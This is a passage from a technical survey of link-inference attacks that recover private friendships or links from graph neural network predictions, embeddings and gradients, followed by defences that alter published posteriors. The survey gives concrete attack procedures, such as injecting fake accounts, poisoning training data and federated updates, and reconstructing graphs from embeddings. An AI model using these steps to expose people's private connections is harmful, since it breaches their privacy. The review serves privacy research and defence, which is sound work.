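$$\frac{\lVert P'_u - P_u \rVert}{\Delta}$$

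4. He repeats this for each node and ranks all pairs by influence.
5. He guesses the density of the graph, $\hat{k}$, and infers a link for the top $\hat{k}\,n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

For 500 nodes, this takes about 500 runs of the model and gives 124,750 pairs to rank. If Bob believes that 1% of pairs are links, he flags roughly the top 1,250.

The main tests used two-layer GCNs in the inductive setting. Wu, Long and colleagues trained a model on the Spanish Twitch graph and attacked it on the graphs of five other countries. They also attacked models on PPI, a set of protein interaction graphs, and on Flickr, a graph of images, and tested three citation graphs in the transductive setting. With the correct density and 500 randomly chosen nodes, the attack had 84% precision and 78% recall on the French Twitch graph, and 90% precision and 92% recall on PPI. The next table shows how the results on the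 Russian Twitch graph change with Bob's guess of the density.

| Guessed density | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the true value | 95.1% | 26.0% |
| half | 87.9% | 48.1% |
| correct | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| double | 43.5% | 95.0% |
| four times | 22.5% | 98.1% |

Much of the fall in precision is unavoidable, because an attacker who flags twice as many pairs as there are links can be right about at most half of them. A precision of 43.5% is therefore close to the best possible. The ranking of pairs is the same in every row, and the guess only changes how many of the top-ranked pairs the attacker flags.

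LinkTeller did much worse on Flickr. Its precision among well-connected nodes was only 18% when it was given the correct graph density. Wu, Long and colleagues suspect that the attacked model had learned little from such a sparse graph, in which case its weights would pass little information along the links.

The LinkTeller paper compares its attack with a similarity attack that uses the correlation distance between posteriors. On the Twitch graphs, the similarity attack had an AUC of 0.51 to 0.54 for randomly chosen nodes, barely better than guessing. This test is not quite fair, because the Twitch task has only two classes. The correlation distance can then only be 0 or 2, depending on whether the nodes share a predicted class, which gives the attack very little information. PPI is a better comparison because the model predicts many labels. On PPI, the similarity attack had an AUC of 0.64,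 while LinkTeller's rounded to 1.00.

LinkTeller depends more on the type of GNN. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so a real link can have very little influence on a prediction. Against a GAT on PPI, LinkTeller's precision and recall both fell to about 13%. The GAT had three layers, and the extra layer may explain part of the drop, since it lets predictions for nodes three steps away react as well.

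### Adding nodes to the graph

Bob controls everyone's features and sees everyone's predictions. An ordinary user of a social network can do neither, but can open new accounts. *Node injection link stealing attack* (2024) uses this approach, called node injection. *GRID* describes a general version for testing whether u and v are linked. The attacker adds a node a, links it to u and asks for a's prediction. Then the attacker adds a second node, b, links it to v and asks for a's prediction again. If the prediction has changed, the effect of adding b has probably reached a through a link between v and u.

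Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2023), in *GNNBleed*, developed this into an attack that never queries the two people it is about. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether Ana and Ben are friends. The attacker opens three accounts. The observer befriends Ana, while the sender and the anchor both befriend Ben. The attacker then changes the sender's features by 10% and records how far the predictions for the observer and the anchor move. The magnitude attack scores the pair by

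$$\frac{\text{change in the observer's prediction}}{\text{change in the anchor's prediction}}$$

The anchor is always two steps from the sender, whoever Ben's friends are. If the model gives the sender little weight, both changes are small, and the ratio corrects for the low weight. LinkTeller lacks this correction when it attacks a GAT.

The sender's signal needs three steps to reach the observer if Ana and Ben are friends, and four if they only have a friend in common, so it never arrives in a two-layer network. Song and colleagues mostly attacked four-layer networks, in which pairs three or more steps apart score exactly zero. The only unconnected pairs that could be mistaken for connected ones are therefore those two steps apart. Song and colleagues tested the attack on these pairs by comparing all the direct neighbours of each of 100 target nodes per graph with all the nodes two steps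 away. They criticise earlier work for choosing unconnected pairs at random, because most such pairs are too far apart to react, which makes an attack look better than it is.

The table gives the AUCs on LastFM for these harder pairs. GIN is a GNN that sums the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. Infiltration is an earlier injection attack that adds a node whose features are all zero. Adding a zero vector changes an average but not a sum, so the attack does not work on GIN.

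| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Infiltration | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | – |
| New accounts without an anchor | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| GNNBleed, magnitude | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GNNBleed, direction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On GCNs, the magnitude attack is barely more accurate than LinkTeller, but it needs far less access and remains accurate on the other architectures. Its F1-score stayed above 0.8 across seven graphs. LinkTeller's fell from above 0.8 on GCNs to about 0.5 on GATs, and similarity attacks scored only about 0.2.

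These F1-scores assume that the attacker knows how many of the tested pairs are links. A real attacker has to choose a threshold. A single threshold for the whole graph works badly, because when someone has few links, their friends of friends can react as strongly as the direct friends of someone with many links. Song and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each target. When the attacker already knew 20% of a target's friends and used their scores to guide the threshold, the magnitude attack on a GCN for LastFM had 99% precision and 65% recall.

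### Graphs that change during the attack

Other people keep using a social network during the attack. If Ana edits her profile between two queries, the observer's prediction changes, and an attacker using the magnitude attack may wrongly attribute that change to the sender.

The direction attack in GNNBleed uses the same three accounts but compares the pattern of change in the anchor's and observer's predictions. Suppose the anchor's three class probabilities change by +0.04, −0.03 and −0.01. If the observer's change by +0.02, −0.015 and −0.005, the pattern is the same at half the size, and the sender is a likely cause. If they change by −0.05, +0.01 and +0.04, the change is larger but probably comes from somewhere else. Cosine distance ignores the size of the changes, while Bray-Curtis distance, which worked best on static graphs, takes some account of it.

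For changing graphs, Song and colleagues repeated the edit and the queries up to 15 times and compared the series of changes. They tested this on two real graphs, one of airline connections and one of financial contacts, and on two social networks to which they added artificial changes. The direction attack reached F1 scores of up to 0.8, while earlier methods scored around 0.2. Its score also fell, to about 0.4, when much of the target's neighbourhood was changing.

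On the two real graphs, magnitude attacks did poorly on nodes whose surroundings changed. Their overall results looked good, but the features in these datasets never change, and many of the tested nodes had stable surroundings. An attacker who cannot tell which nodes are stable would not know which results to trust.

### Tampering with training

The attacks described so far do not change the trained weights. Two others interfere with training and depend less exclusively on the path between two nodes.

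*VertexSerum* (Ding, Duan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker contributes about 10% of the nodes in the training data and knows the links among them. The attacker trains a GNN on this part of the graph and uses it to find small changes to the node features that make the posteriors of linked nodes more alike and those of unlinked nodes less alike. The model's owner then trains on the altered data. Afterwards, the attacker compares posteriors much as He and colleagues did, using a classifier trained on the known links. VertexSerum is therefore still a similarity attack, but the altered training data make similarity a better indicator of a link, particularly for pairs of nodes in the same class.

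Ding and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.8% over the earlier similarity attack, but they also replaced the earlier classifier with an attention-based one, which can weigh its inputs against each other. Averaging their same-class AUCs over four graphs and three architectures separates the two effects.

| Classifier | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.877 | 0.879 |
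| With attention | 0.940 | 0.963 |

The better classifier alone provides almost three quarters of the gain. Poisoning adds another 0.023 with that classifier, but almost nothing with the earlier one.

In federated learning, several organisations, called clients, train a model together by sending weight updates to a central server without sharing their data. Some links may run between nodes that different clients hold. *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one malicious client can look for the hidden neighbours of a node u that it holds. The paper's stronger attack, GALIA, starts once the model has almost finished learning. The client records the posteriors of the nodes it wants to test. For the next 40 rounds of training, it sends updates that make the model worse at classifying u, while training normally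 on its other nodes. It then infers a link between u and each tested node whose posterior has shifted by a large amount. A simpler variant gives u a false label, so the client only has to alter its own data.

With five clients and a GCN, GALIA had 95% precision and 99% recall on Cora, compared with 77% and 85% for LinkTeller. The label-flipping variant had 94% precision and 97% recall.

GALIA's evidence for a particular link is weaker than these figures suggest. Its updates change the weights that all nodes share, so the posterior of a node with no path to u can also shift. Yang and colleagues report that, on Cora, these shifts distinguish direct neighbours from unlinked nodes with an AUC of 0.98. The AUC is 0.96 for nodes two steps away against unlinked nodes, but only 0.72 for direct neighbours against nodes two steps away. GALIA clearly detects that a node is near u, but it is much less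 reliable at telling whether the node is a direct neighbour or two steps away. This is hard to reconcile with a precision of 95%, which counts an inferred neighbour as correct only if its distance is right, unless few of the tested nodes were two steps away.

### What the attacks cost

All of the attacks above require control over some of the model's inputs or its training, and they leave traces that the owner might notice. An attacker who infers links by comparing nodes' predictions for similarity only has to query the model for those predictions.

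| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the owner might notice |
|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller | the features of every node under study | many nearly identical requests |
| GNNBleed | three accounts linked to the people under study | less accurate predictions near those accounts |
| VertexSerum | about 10% of the training nodes | small changes in features |
| GALIA | one client's updates for 40 rounds | a large drop in training accuracy |

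LinkTeller's queries are recognisable because Bob repeatedly sends the same set of nodes with one node slightly altered each time. Wu, Long and colleagues test defences that add noise to the graph, and they also suggest watching for this pattern or limiting the number of queries. They give no guarantee that either would work, and a limit would also affect honest users who need many predictions.

GNNBleed can reuse its three accounts, but it needs new links for each pair, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pairs. People have to accept the links. Song and colleagues give the example of someone posing as a university alumnus to make contacts on LinkedIn. Tools that explain a GNN's predictions rarely ranked the added accounts among the main influences on a target, so an owner might not find them that way. The feature changes are easier to spot. On changing graphs,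 an effective attack often needed edits larger than the ordinary changes around it. Some industrial systems use only a sample of each node's neighbours. If the sample leaves out the attacker's accounts, the magnitude attack fails, and the direction attack weakens when the samples are very small.

VertexSerum is the hardest attack to notice because it barely changes the accuracy of the owner's model. But the attacker has to insert the altered data before training, and poisoning worked less well when that data arrived in the last of several batches. GALIA is easier to notice because training accuracy on Cora fell from about 95% to 71% during the attack and recovered only to around 84% afterwards. FLDetector, a defence that looks for suspicious updates, cut GALIA's precision on Cora from 95% to 70%, so most of the attack's inferences were still correct.

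An owner can block LinkTeller by storing the features and accepting only node identifiers, as in the transductive setting. This does not stop an attacker who can open accounts and edit their profiles, provided the model runs on the updated graph. If users supply the links with each query, as in the setting that Wu, He and colleagues studied, a change in features never passes along a private link, so the resulting changes in predictions reveal nothing about the private graph.

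## Inferring links from node embeddings

An attacker who already holds the node embeddings doesn't need to query the model or alter its inputs. They can compare as many pairs of vectors as they like on their own computer, so the model's owner sees no suspicious requests and cannot limit the number of comparisons. An embedding also usually contains more numbers per node than a posterior.

### Who receives embeddings

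Data owners sometimes assume that embeddings are safer to share than the raw graph. *Link Membership Inference Attacks against Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2023) describes two ways they might share them. An owner may upload embeddings to an outside service, such as Google's Embedding Projector, a website that plots vectors. Or several social apps may train a joint model of their users and exchange the embeddings each computes from its own graph. If people sign in to all the apps with the same Google account, each company can match the vectors to users and look for friendships that exist only on another company's app.

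Organisations also share embeddings in vertical federated learning, where they train one model together using different data on the same people. Zari, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Link inference attacks in vertical federated graph learning*, give the example of a social network and a second company that want to improve the adverts they recommend. The social network has the friendship graph, and the second company has other information about the same users. The social network runs a GNN on its graph and sends the embeddings only to a server, which combines them with vectors from the second company and makes the predictions.

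Zhou and colleagues mention search and recommendation services as possible recipients of the embeddings. These services need the embeddings themselves if they work by finding nearby vectors. A recipient who also has the model's trained weights can make more use of the embeddings.

There is little evidence that any of this happens with private graphs. The Embedding Projector is a real tool, but Wang and Wang don't document anyone uploading vectors from a confidential graph. The advertising partnership and the exchange between social apps are illustrations. The experiments below show what a recipient of embeddings could infer, but not how common such recipients are.

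An owner may instead release one vector for a whole graph, for example one per molecule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked such vectors in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack infers statistics of the graph and whether it contains a particular subgraph, and reconstructs a candidate for its full structure. But if a whole social network has only one vector, the attacker has no separate vectors for Ana and Ben to compare. Even if the attacker reconstructed the network perfectly, its nodes would have no names, so the attacker would still have to work out which one is Ana.

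### Vectors trained to record links

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar, 2020) introduced an early attack that uses a decoder to infer a graph's links from its node embeddings. According to Wang and Wang, the attacker needs an auxiliary graph from the same distribution as the target, such as another part of the same network. The attacker uses this graph to train an encoder, which computes embeddings from the graph, and the decoder, which recovers the adjacency matrix from the embeddings. The attacker then applies the decoder to the target's embeddings to guess the private links.

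Wang and Wang dropped the requirement for a matching auxiliary graph. They also studied embeddings that a model learns without any class labels, which are convenient to share because the owner doesn't have to choose a task in advance. They attacked four methods:

- DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph, from friend to friend, and gives similar vectors to people who appear close together on these walks.
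- node2vec works in the same way, but the owner can steer the walks to stay nearby or go further afield.
- LINE learns directly from the links and gives connected people similar vectors.
- A graph autoencoder (GAE) computes embeddings with a GCN and learns to rebuild the adjacency matrix from them.

A GAE estimates the probability of a link between u and v from the dot product of their embeddings:

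$$P(A_{uv} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_u \cdot h_v}}$$

Suppose Ana's embedding is (2, 0), Ben's is (1.5, 1) and Cal's is (−1, 2). The formula gives a probability of 0.95 for Ana and Ben, 0.62 for Ben and Cal, and 0.12 for Ana and Cal, which matches the real friendships. Anyone who receives the vectors can do this calculation, because the formula contains no trained weights. A GAE's embeddings reveal links because the owner trained them to record links, whereas a GNN classifier reveals links as a side effect of predicting classes.

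Both of Wang and Wang's attacks represent a pair of nodes by the dot product, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance of their embeddings. An attacker with no other graph computes these values for all pairs and uses a clustering algorithm to split the pairs into two groups. The attacker then infers that the pairs in the group with the higher average similarity are linked. In most tests, this attack classified between 62% and 93% of pairs correctly, where half the pairs were linked.

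An attacker with a shadow graph can train embedding models on samples of it and then train a classifier on the same three numbers, much as in the shadow attacks on posteriors. The next table gives the AUCs for this attack when the shadow graph came from the same dataset as the target. DBLP here is a sample of 10,000 authors, where two authors are linked if they have published together.

| Graph | node2vec | DeepWalk | LINE | GAE |
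|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| LastFM | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Cora | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Citeseer | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Pubmed | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Wang and Wang also measured how many links the attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of unconnected pairs. With LINE, it found 99% of the links on Cora and Citeseer and between 42% and 46% on the other graphs. With the other three methods, it found between 8% and 37%. Because links are rare, if the attack searched the whole Cora graph at that false alarm rate, only about 13% of the pairs it flagged would be real links with LINE, and about 3% with node2vec.

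Wang and Wang also ran Duddu and colleagues' decoder attack, with 70% of the target's links as its auxiliary graph. Their own classifier's AUC was still 0.03 to 0.21 higher on node2vec, DeepWalk and GAE. Their results for the decoder on LINE contradict each other. On Cora, they report that it finds 95% of links at a 1% false alarm rate, which implies an AUC of at least 0.94, but they also report an AUC of 0.60.

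The choice of shadow graph mattered much more for some embeddings than for others. With LINE, a classifier trained on Citeseer was 95% accurate on Cora, compared with 96% for one trained on Cora itself. With DeepWalk, a classifier trained on Citeseer was only 56% accurate on Pubmed, compared with 87% for one trained on Pubmed.

The three similarity measures also worked better than the embeddings themselves. When Wang and Wang gave the classifier both nodes' full vectors instead, the AUC for node2vec on Cora fell from 0.93 to 0.77. They attribute such drops to overfitting, since the full vectors give the classifier many more inputs. Another likely reason is that the individual numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Rotating all the vectors together changes the numbers but not the similarities, so two separately trained models can represent similar structure with quite different numbers.

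### Why short-range embeddings leak more

LINE was the most vulnerable method on four of the five graphs and tied with node2vec on Pubmed. Wang and Wang attribute this to LINE's vectors preserving only direct links, whereas GAE in these tests also covered nodes two steps apart, and DeepWalk and node2vec covered nodes up to five steps apart.

To test this explanation, they varied the range from one to four steps for the three methods that allow it. The attack was most accurate when the embeddings preserved only direct links. Accuracy dropped mostly between one and two steps, and usually changed little beyond that.

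Embeddings with a longer range capture more of the graph, but comparing them can mislead an attacker. If training makes only friends' vectors similar, similarity is a reliable sign of friendship. If training also brings friends of friends together, Ana's and Cal's vectors become similar because both know Ben, and an attacker who compares them may wrongly infer a link. The experiment tested only attacks based on similarity, so it doesn't show that long-range embeddings contain less information about direct links. A different attack might still extract that information.

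The attack also became more accurate as Wang and Wang increased the length of the embeddings from 32 to 256 numbers. They attribute this to the extra structural information that longer embeddings can hold.

The embeddings that leaked most were often not the most useful. When Wang and Wang used the embeddings to classify nodes, LINE had the lowest AUC of the four methods on LastFM, Cora and Citeseer. On Cora, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.90 for GAE. On these graphs, an owner who needs embeddings only for classification could get better results with less leakage by switching from LINE to another method. The leakage would still be considerable, because the attack's AUC on Cora was at least 0.87 for every method.

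### Rebuilding the graph with a copy of the model

An attacker who has a GNN's trained weights can look for a graph that would make the model produce the released embeddings. *GraphMI* (2021) is an earlier attack of this type, which adjusts a guessed graph until the model's predictions match the known class labels. Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to the model's internal layers in an attack called MC-GRA. The attacker:

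1. assigns a link probability to every pair of nodes and uses these probabilities to draw a guessed graph, with some random noise
2. runs the model on the guessed graph, using the known weights and node features
3. compares each released layer with the same layer from the guessed graph, and does the same for the predictions if they are available
4. adjusts the link probabilities to make the two sets of results agree better, and repeats the process 1,500 times
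5. ranks the pairs by their final probabilities, or infers a link wherever the probability is above 0.5

If Â is the guessed graph, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\alpha_p \sum_{\ell} d\big(H_A^{(\ell)}, H_{\hat A}^{(\ell)}\big) + \alpha_o\, d\big(P_A, P_{\hat A}\big) + \alpha_s\, d\big(Y, P_{\hat A}\big) - \alpha_c\, R(\hat A)$$

The first term compares embeddings, the second compares posteriors (P), and the third compares the guessed graph's posteriors with the true labels (Y). The attacker leaves out any term that requires information they don't have. R is large when many link probabilities are close to 0.5, so subtracting it favours probabilities close to 0 or 1. The α values set the weight of each term.

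The function d is HSIC, a statistical measure of dependence. It is high when nodes that are similar in one table are also similar in the other, even if the numbers differ. A wrong graph may therefore score well, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that maximising this agreement is not the same as recovering the real graph. They add noise partly because, without it, informative features might reproduce the released embeddings almost regardless of which links the attacker guesses.

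For heterophilic graphs, a variant called MC-GRA+ adds a preference for links between nodes with different predictions. It scores each pair as one minus the dot product of their posteriors. With the invented posteriors from the earlier example, Ana and Cal would score 0.82, and Ana and Ben 0.51. This helps only if links tend to join different classes and the model predicts those classes fairly well.

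The table below gives the AUCs of attacks on a two-layer GCN for the six graphs that have node features. Cornell and Wisconsin are small graphs of web pages, like Texas. The first column uses the dot product of two nodes' features, and the others use MC-GRA or MC-GRA+ with the features and the information shown.

| Graph | Features alone | Predictions | Embeddings | Labels | Labels and embeddings |
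|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Citeseer | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.912 | 0.918 | 0.930 |
| AIDS | 0.521 | 0.567 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.603 |
| Texas | 0.561 | 0.725 | 0.752 | 0.763 | 0.752 |
| Cornell | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.646 | 0.698 |
| Wisconsin | 0.626 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.773 | 0.830 |

Embeddings were modestly more useful to the attacker than predictions on all six graphs. On three other graphs, which have no node features, predictions were slightly more useful. With GPR-GNN, a model designed to handle heterophily by learning how much weight to give nodes at different distances, embeddings were more useful on all nine graphs, and the gap was sometimes much larger. On Cornell, for example, the attack's AUC was 0.843 with embeddings and 0.640 with predictions.

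An attacker who knows every node's label may gain little from embeddings. On Cora, the features, labels and trained weights already give an AUC of 0.896, and adding the embeddings raises it by only 0.009. On Texas, adding them lowers the AUC, perhaps because the terms in the objective favour different graphs. The gain also depends on the architecture. For a four-layer GAT on Cora, adding embeddings to the features and labels raises the AUC from 0.869 to 0.957.

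Zhou and colleagues also compared MC-GRA with GraphMI when neither attack had the node features.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | AIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMI | 0.802 | 0.759 | 0.575 |
| MC-GRA with labels | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.525 |
| MC-GRA with embeddings | 0.834 | 0.887 | 0.575 |
| MC-GRA with labels, embeddings and predictions | 0.883 | 0.914 | 0.580 |

GraphMI relies on labels, so the second row is the fairest comparison. MC-GRA did clearly better on the two citation graphs but worse on AIDS. Even with all three kinds of information, it beat GraphMI on AIDS by only 0.005.

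MC-GRA requires white-box access, which is a much stronger assumption than having only the embeddings. It also takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to adjust a probability for every pair of nodes. Citeseer, the largest graph in the main tests, has about 5.5 million pairs, while a network with a million users has about 500 billion. Zhou and colleagues suggest restricting the search on larger graphs, for example to pairs that already look similar, but the attacker would then miss any link outside those pairs.

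### Gradients in vertical federated learning

In the advertising example, the server can attack the social network's embeddings directly. Zari and colleagues describe an attack by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) in which a server that knows part of the graph trains a graph autoencoder to predict the remaining links. Zari and colleagues instead ask what the second company could learn without ever seeing the graph or the social network's embeddings.

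During training, the server sends the second company a gradient for each user. The gradient shows how a small change to the vector the company supplied for that user would affect the model's error. The company computes the cosine similarity between two users' gradients and infers a link if the similarity is above a threshold. The company follows the training procedure and needs no known links, unless it uses some to choose the threshold.

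A simplified model with two classes shows why this can work. If the server has a single layer, the gradient for user i is

$$g_i = (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\,w$$

Here $y_i$ is the true class, 0 or 1, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1, and w is a vector of weights shared by all users. Suppose Ana and Ben are in class 1, with predictions of 0.7 and 0.6, and Cal is in class 0, with a prediction of 0.2. Their gradients are −0.3w, −0.4w and 0.2w, so Ana's and Ben's point in the same direction, opposite to Cal's. From these directions the company learns which users share a class, and under homophily these users are more likely to be friends.

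The gradient attack flagged almost exactly the same pairs as a simple comparison of labels. Zari and colleagues tested it on 10,000 linked and 10,000 unlinked pairs from Photo, the graph of Amazon products. It found 81% of the links and wrongly flagged 16% of the unlinked pairs. An attack that inferred a link whenever two products had the same label flagged 9,717 of the 9,740 pairs that the gradient attack flagged. The gradients therefore revealed links mainly by revealing labels. In the simplified model, the direction of a gradient doesn't depend on the graph, so deleting a link before training would not hide it from this attack.

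Zari and colleagues also report an accuracy of 82% on Cora, but this figure is hard to interpret. They show that the accuracy of the label attack over all pairs is

$$2hd - d + \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1 - \sum_c \alpha_c^2\right)$$

where h is the homophily, d is the density of the graph, N is the number of nodes and $\alpha_c$ is the share of nodes in class c. When links are rare, d is close to zero, and the accuracy is roughly the share of all pairs that belong to different classes. Homophily hardly affects it. On Cora, this share is 82%, but an attacker who always answered "no link" would be right about 99.9% of the time. The results on Photo are more informative because they separate links found from false alarms.

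The attack was most effective early in training, because the gradients shrink towards zero as the model's predictions improve. A company would therefore need to save the gradients from the first rounds. It would not need to contribute much data, since the attack's AUC stayed roughly the same whether the company held 10% or 90% of the features.

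## Defences that alter only the published predictions

In a posterior-only defence, the owner alters a node's posterior after the model has computed it, and users see only the altered version. The graph, the training and the embeddings do not change. The owner may base the alteration on the posterior alone or also use the private graph. Adding fake nodes to the graph, as *How Feasible is Augmenting Fake Nodes with Learnable Features as a Counter-strategy* proposes, is not a posterior-only defence because it also changes the embeddings.

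Altering only the published predictions lets owners protect a model that is already in use without retraining it. If the alteration never changes which class has the highest probability, the model's accuracy stays the same. The protection is meant for attackers who see only posteriors, not for those who hold the embeddings.

### Publishing less detail

The simplest defences are to publish fewer numbers or coarser ones. In the earlier invented example, Ana's posterior was 0.70 for sport, 0.20 for music and 0.10 for games. Ben's was 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and Cal's was 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70.

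Rounding these numbers to one decimal place changes nothing. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) tests much coarser rounding, to two bits, as a defence against model stealing, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers. Two bits allow only four values, for example 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Ana and Ben then both get 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which makes their friendship look more likely than before. Cal gets 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Ana and Ben are now equally far from Cal, so the attacker can no longer tell that Ben, not Ana, is Cal's friend.

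Rounding can also hide the predicted class from honest users. A posterior of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 becomes 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so the top two classes tie. *GraphIP-Bench* reports that two-bit rounding did notably worse where classes had similar scores.

Another defence is to publish only the most likely classes. With three classes, this can hide nothing, because anyone who sees a node's top two probabilities can work out the third. He et al. tested releasing the top two classes against attack 3, which trains on known links. The attack's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.958 on Citeseer, from 0.882 to 0.876 on ENZYMES, and more sharply on AIDS, from 0.961 to 0.855. Across all eight graphs, the AUC with this defence was between 0.839 and 0.958.

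The owner can go further and publish only the predicted class. The attacker learns that Ana and Ben are both "sport" and Cal is "games". Under homophily, a shared class is still strong evidence of a link, as the earlier calculation for Cora showed. In the Computers dataset, Ding and colleagues found that 78% of linked pairs and 21% of unlinked pairs share a class, so comparing labels alone would give an AUC of about 0.79.

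Releasing only labels protects links within a class much better than releasing full posteriors, which allowed Zhang and colleagues' attacks to reach AUCs of up to 0.82 on Cora for pairs with the same predicted class. If only labels are released, all pairs in which both people are labelled "sport" look identical, so an attacker comparing labels cannot tell which of two fellow sports fans Ana knows.

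### The tests on inductive models

Wu, He and colleagues tested label-only release on their six inductive models, using an attack adapted to it. The attacker writes each label as a list with a 1 for the predicted class and zeros elsewhere, adds the two lists for a pair of nodes, and trains a classifier on the sums. The sum for Ana and Ben is (2, 0, 0), and the sum for Ben and Cal is (1, 0, 1). The attacker queries each node once and does not alter any features to see whether predictions change.

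The defence reduced the attack's AUC by at most 5.8% on DBLP and Pubmed and made little difference on the other four graphs. The models usually gave one class a much higher probability than the rest, so the full posteriors gave the attacker little more information than the labels alone.

Wu, He and colleagues then checked whether the attack still works when the top probability is close to the others. They softened the posteriors with a temperature of 20, dividing the model's scores by 20 before turning them into probabilities. Ana's posterior would become 0.351, 0.330 and 0.319, and Ben's 0.347, 0.335 and 0.317. The attack improved on most graphs. Wu, He and colleagues attribute this to the extra information about the less likely classes, whose probabilities had been close to zero. Softening doesn't remove any information either, because an attacker who knows the temperature and sees enough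 decimal places can raise each number to the 20th power and rescale the results to recover the original posterior.

Their second defence changes the graph before training, so it is not posterior-only. It aims for edge differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one link can affect the probability of any output. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon is stricter. Wu, He and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 with two methods:

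- EdgeRand flips entries of the adjacency matrix at random.
- LapGraph adds random noise to every entry, then keeps the largest entries as links, using a noisy count of the real links to decide how many to keep.

EdgeRand reduced the attack's success and the model's accuracy together, and the model was no longer usable by the time the attack was close to random guessing. On DBLP, the attack stayed effective even after the model had lost accuracy. LapGraph clearly weakened the attack only on the two Amazon graphs, where it also made the model less accurate. On the other four graphs, it made the model much worse but hardly weakened the attack.

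Both defences probably failed because an attacker can infer links by recognising that two nodes belong to the same class. Neither hiding the probabilities nor altering some links prevents this as long as the model still classifies well.

### Adding random noise

An owner can also add random noise to each probability. If the noise changes Ana's posterior to 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12, her distance from Ben happens to fall from 0.14 to 0.07. Small independent changes often leave friends with similar posteriors, while large ones can change the predicted class.

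*Membership Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a defence against membership inference that is meant to limit the amount of noise. The model's owner shuffles the probabilities, groups them into bins, adds noise to each bin and puts the probabilities back in their original order. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tests noise against attacks that infer aggregate facts about a group of nodes, and reports that it cut their accuracy to around 50%. But the noise scales ranged from 0.1 to 10, and the larger ones exceed the full range of a probability, which is 0 to 1. Because neither defence was aimed at link inference, these results don't show how well noise protects links.

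If the owner draws fresh noise for each answer, an attacker can repeat the query and average the results. With independent noise, averaging 100 answers reduces the typical error to a tenth. In a test in *ADAGE* (2025), a defence against stealing GNNs, repeating each query fewer than 200 times gave the attacker no clear benefit. A thousand repetitions helped, but even 2,000 did not make the attack as strong as it was against an undefended model. *ADAGE* suggests always giving the same query the same noise, so that averaging cannot remove it.

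This works well when users send only a node's identifier. It is harder when they can edit features, because a tiny edit creates a new query. If each new query gets fresh noise, the attacker can average the predictions from many slightly different versions. Song and colleagues repeat edits and compare average changes to filter out other users' activity, and the same approach might filter out the noise added as a defence.

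### How GRID disguises links

He et al. suggested in 2020 that an owner could add noise to predictions, chosen to fool an attacker. *GRID* uses such noise specifically to protect links. For each altered node, the owner uses the private graph to find noise that makes the node's neighbours look more like nodes several steps away.

The owner could instead make linked nodes as dissimilar as possible, but an attacker who knew this could reverse the score and infer links from low similarity. Small changes can also lower the similarity of linked nodes by only a limited amount. On Cora, the average cosine similarity is 0.94 for linked nodes and 0.63 for unlinked ones.

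GRID measures the similarity of two posteriors by adding their cosine similarity and their correlation. For node i, with posterior $v_i$ and noise $s_i$, the owner looks for the noise that minimises

$$D_i = \sum_{j \in P_i} \mathrm{sim}(v_i + s_i, v_j) - \sum_{k \in Q_i} \mathrm{sim}(v_i + s_i, v_k)$$

where $P_i$ contains the node's direct neighbours and $Q_i$ contains the nodes n steps away. The main experiments use n = 3. The noise must satisfy three conditions:

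- The class with the highest probability stays the same.
- The altered numbers are still probabilities and add up to 1.
- The absolute changes add up to no more than a budget θ.

With θ = 0.4, the owner can move at most 0.2 of the probability from some classes to others. For example, the owner could change Ana's posterior from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Cal is two steps from Ana, so this example uses n = 2.

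| Pair | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben (friends) | 1.95 | 1.67 |
| Ana and Cal (two steps apart) | −0.41 | 0.32 |

The gap between the two pairs falls from 2.36 to 1.35, and Ana's predicted class is still sport. As written, the objective can push the gap below zero, so with a large enough budget the owner could make friends look less similar than distant pairs, which is the reversal that GRID is supposed to avoid.

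If the owner altered both ends of a link separately, the two changes could cancel out. GRID therefore alters only a set of "core" nodes, which the owner selects as follows:

1. Estimate the average similarity of nodes n steps apart, using up to 1,000 such pairs.
2. Sort the links from most to least similar, and skip any link already below that average.
3. For each remaining link, if neither end is a core node yet, add the one whose similarities to its neighbours have the larger total.

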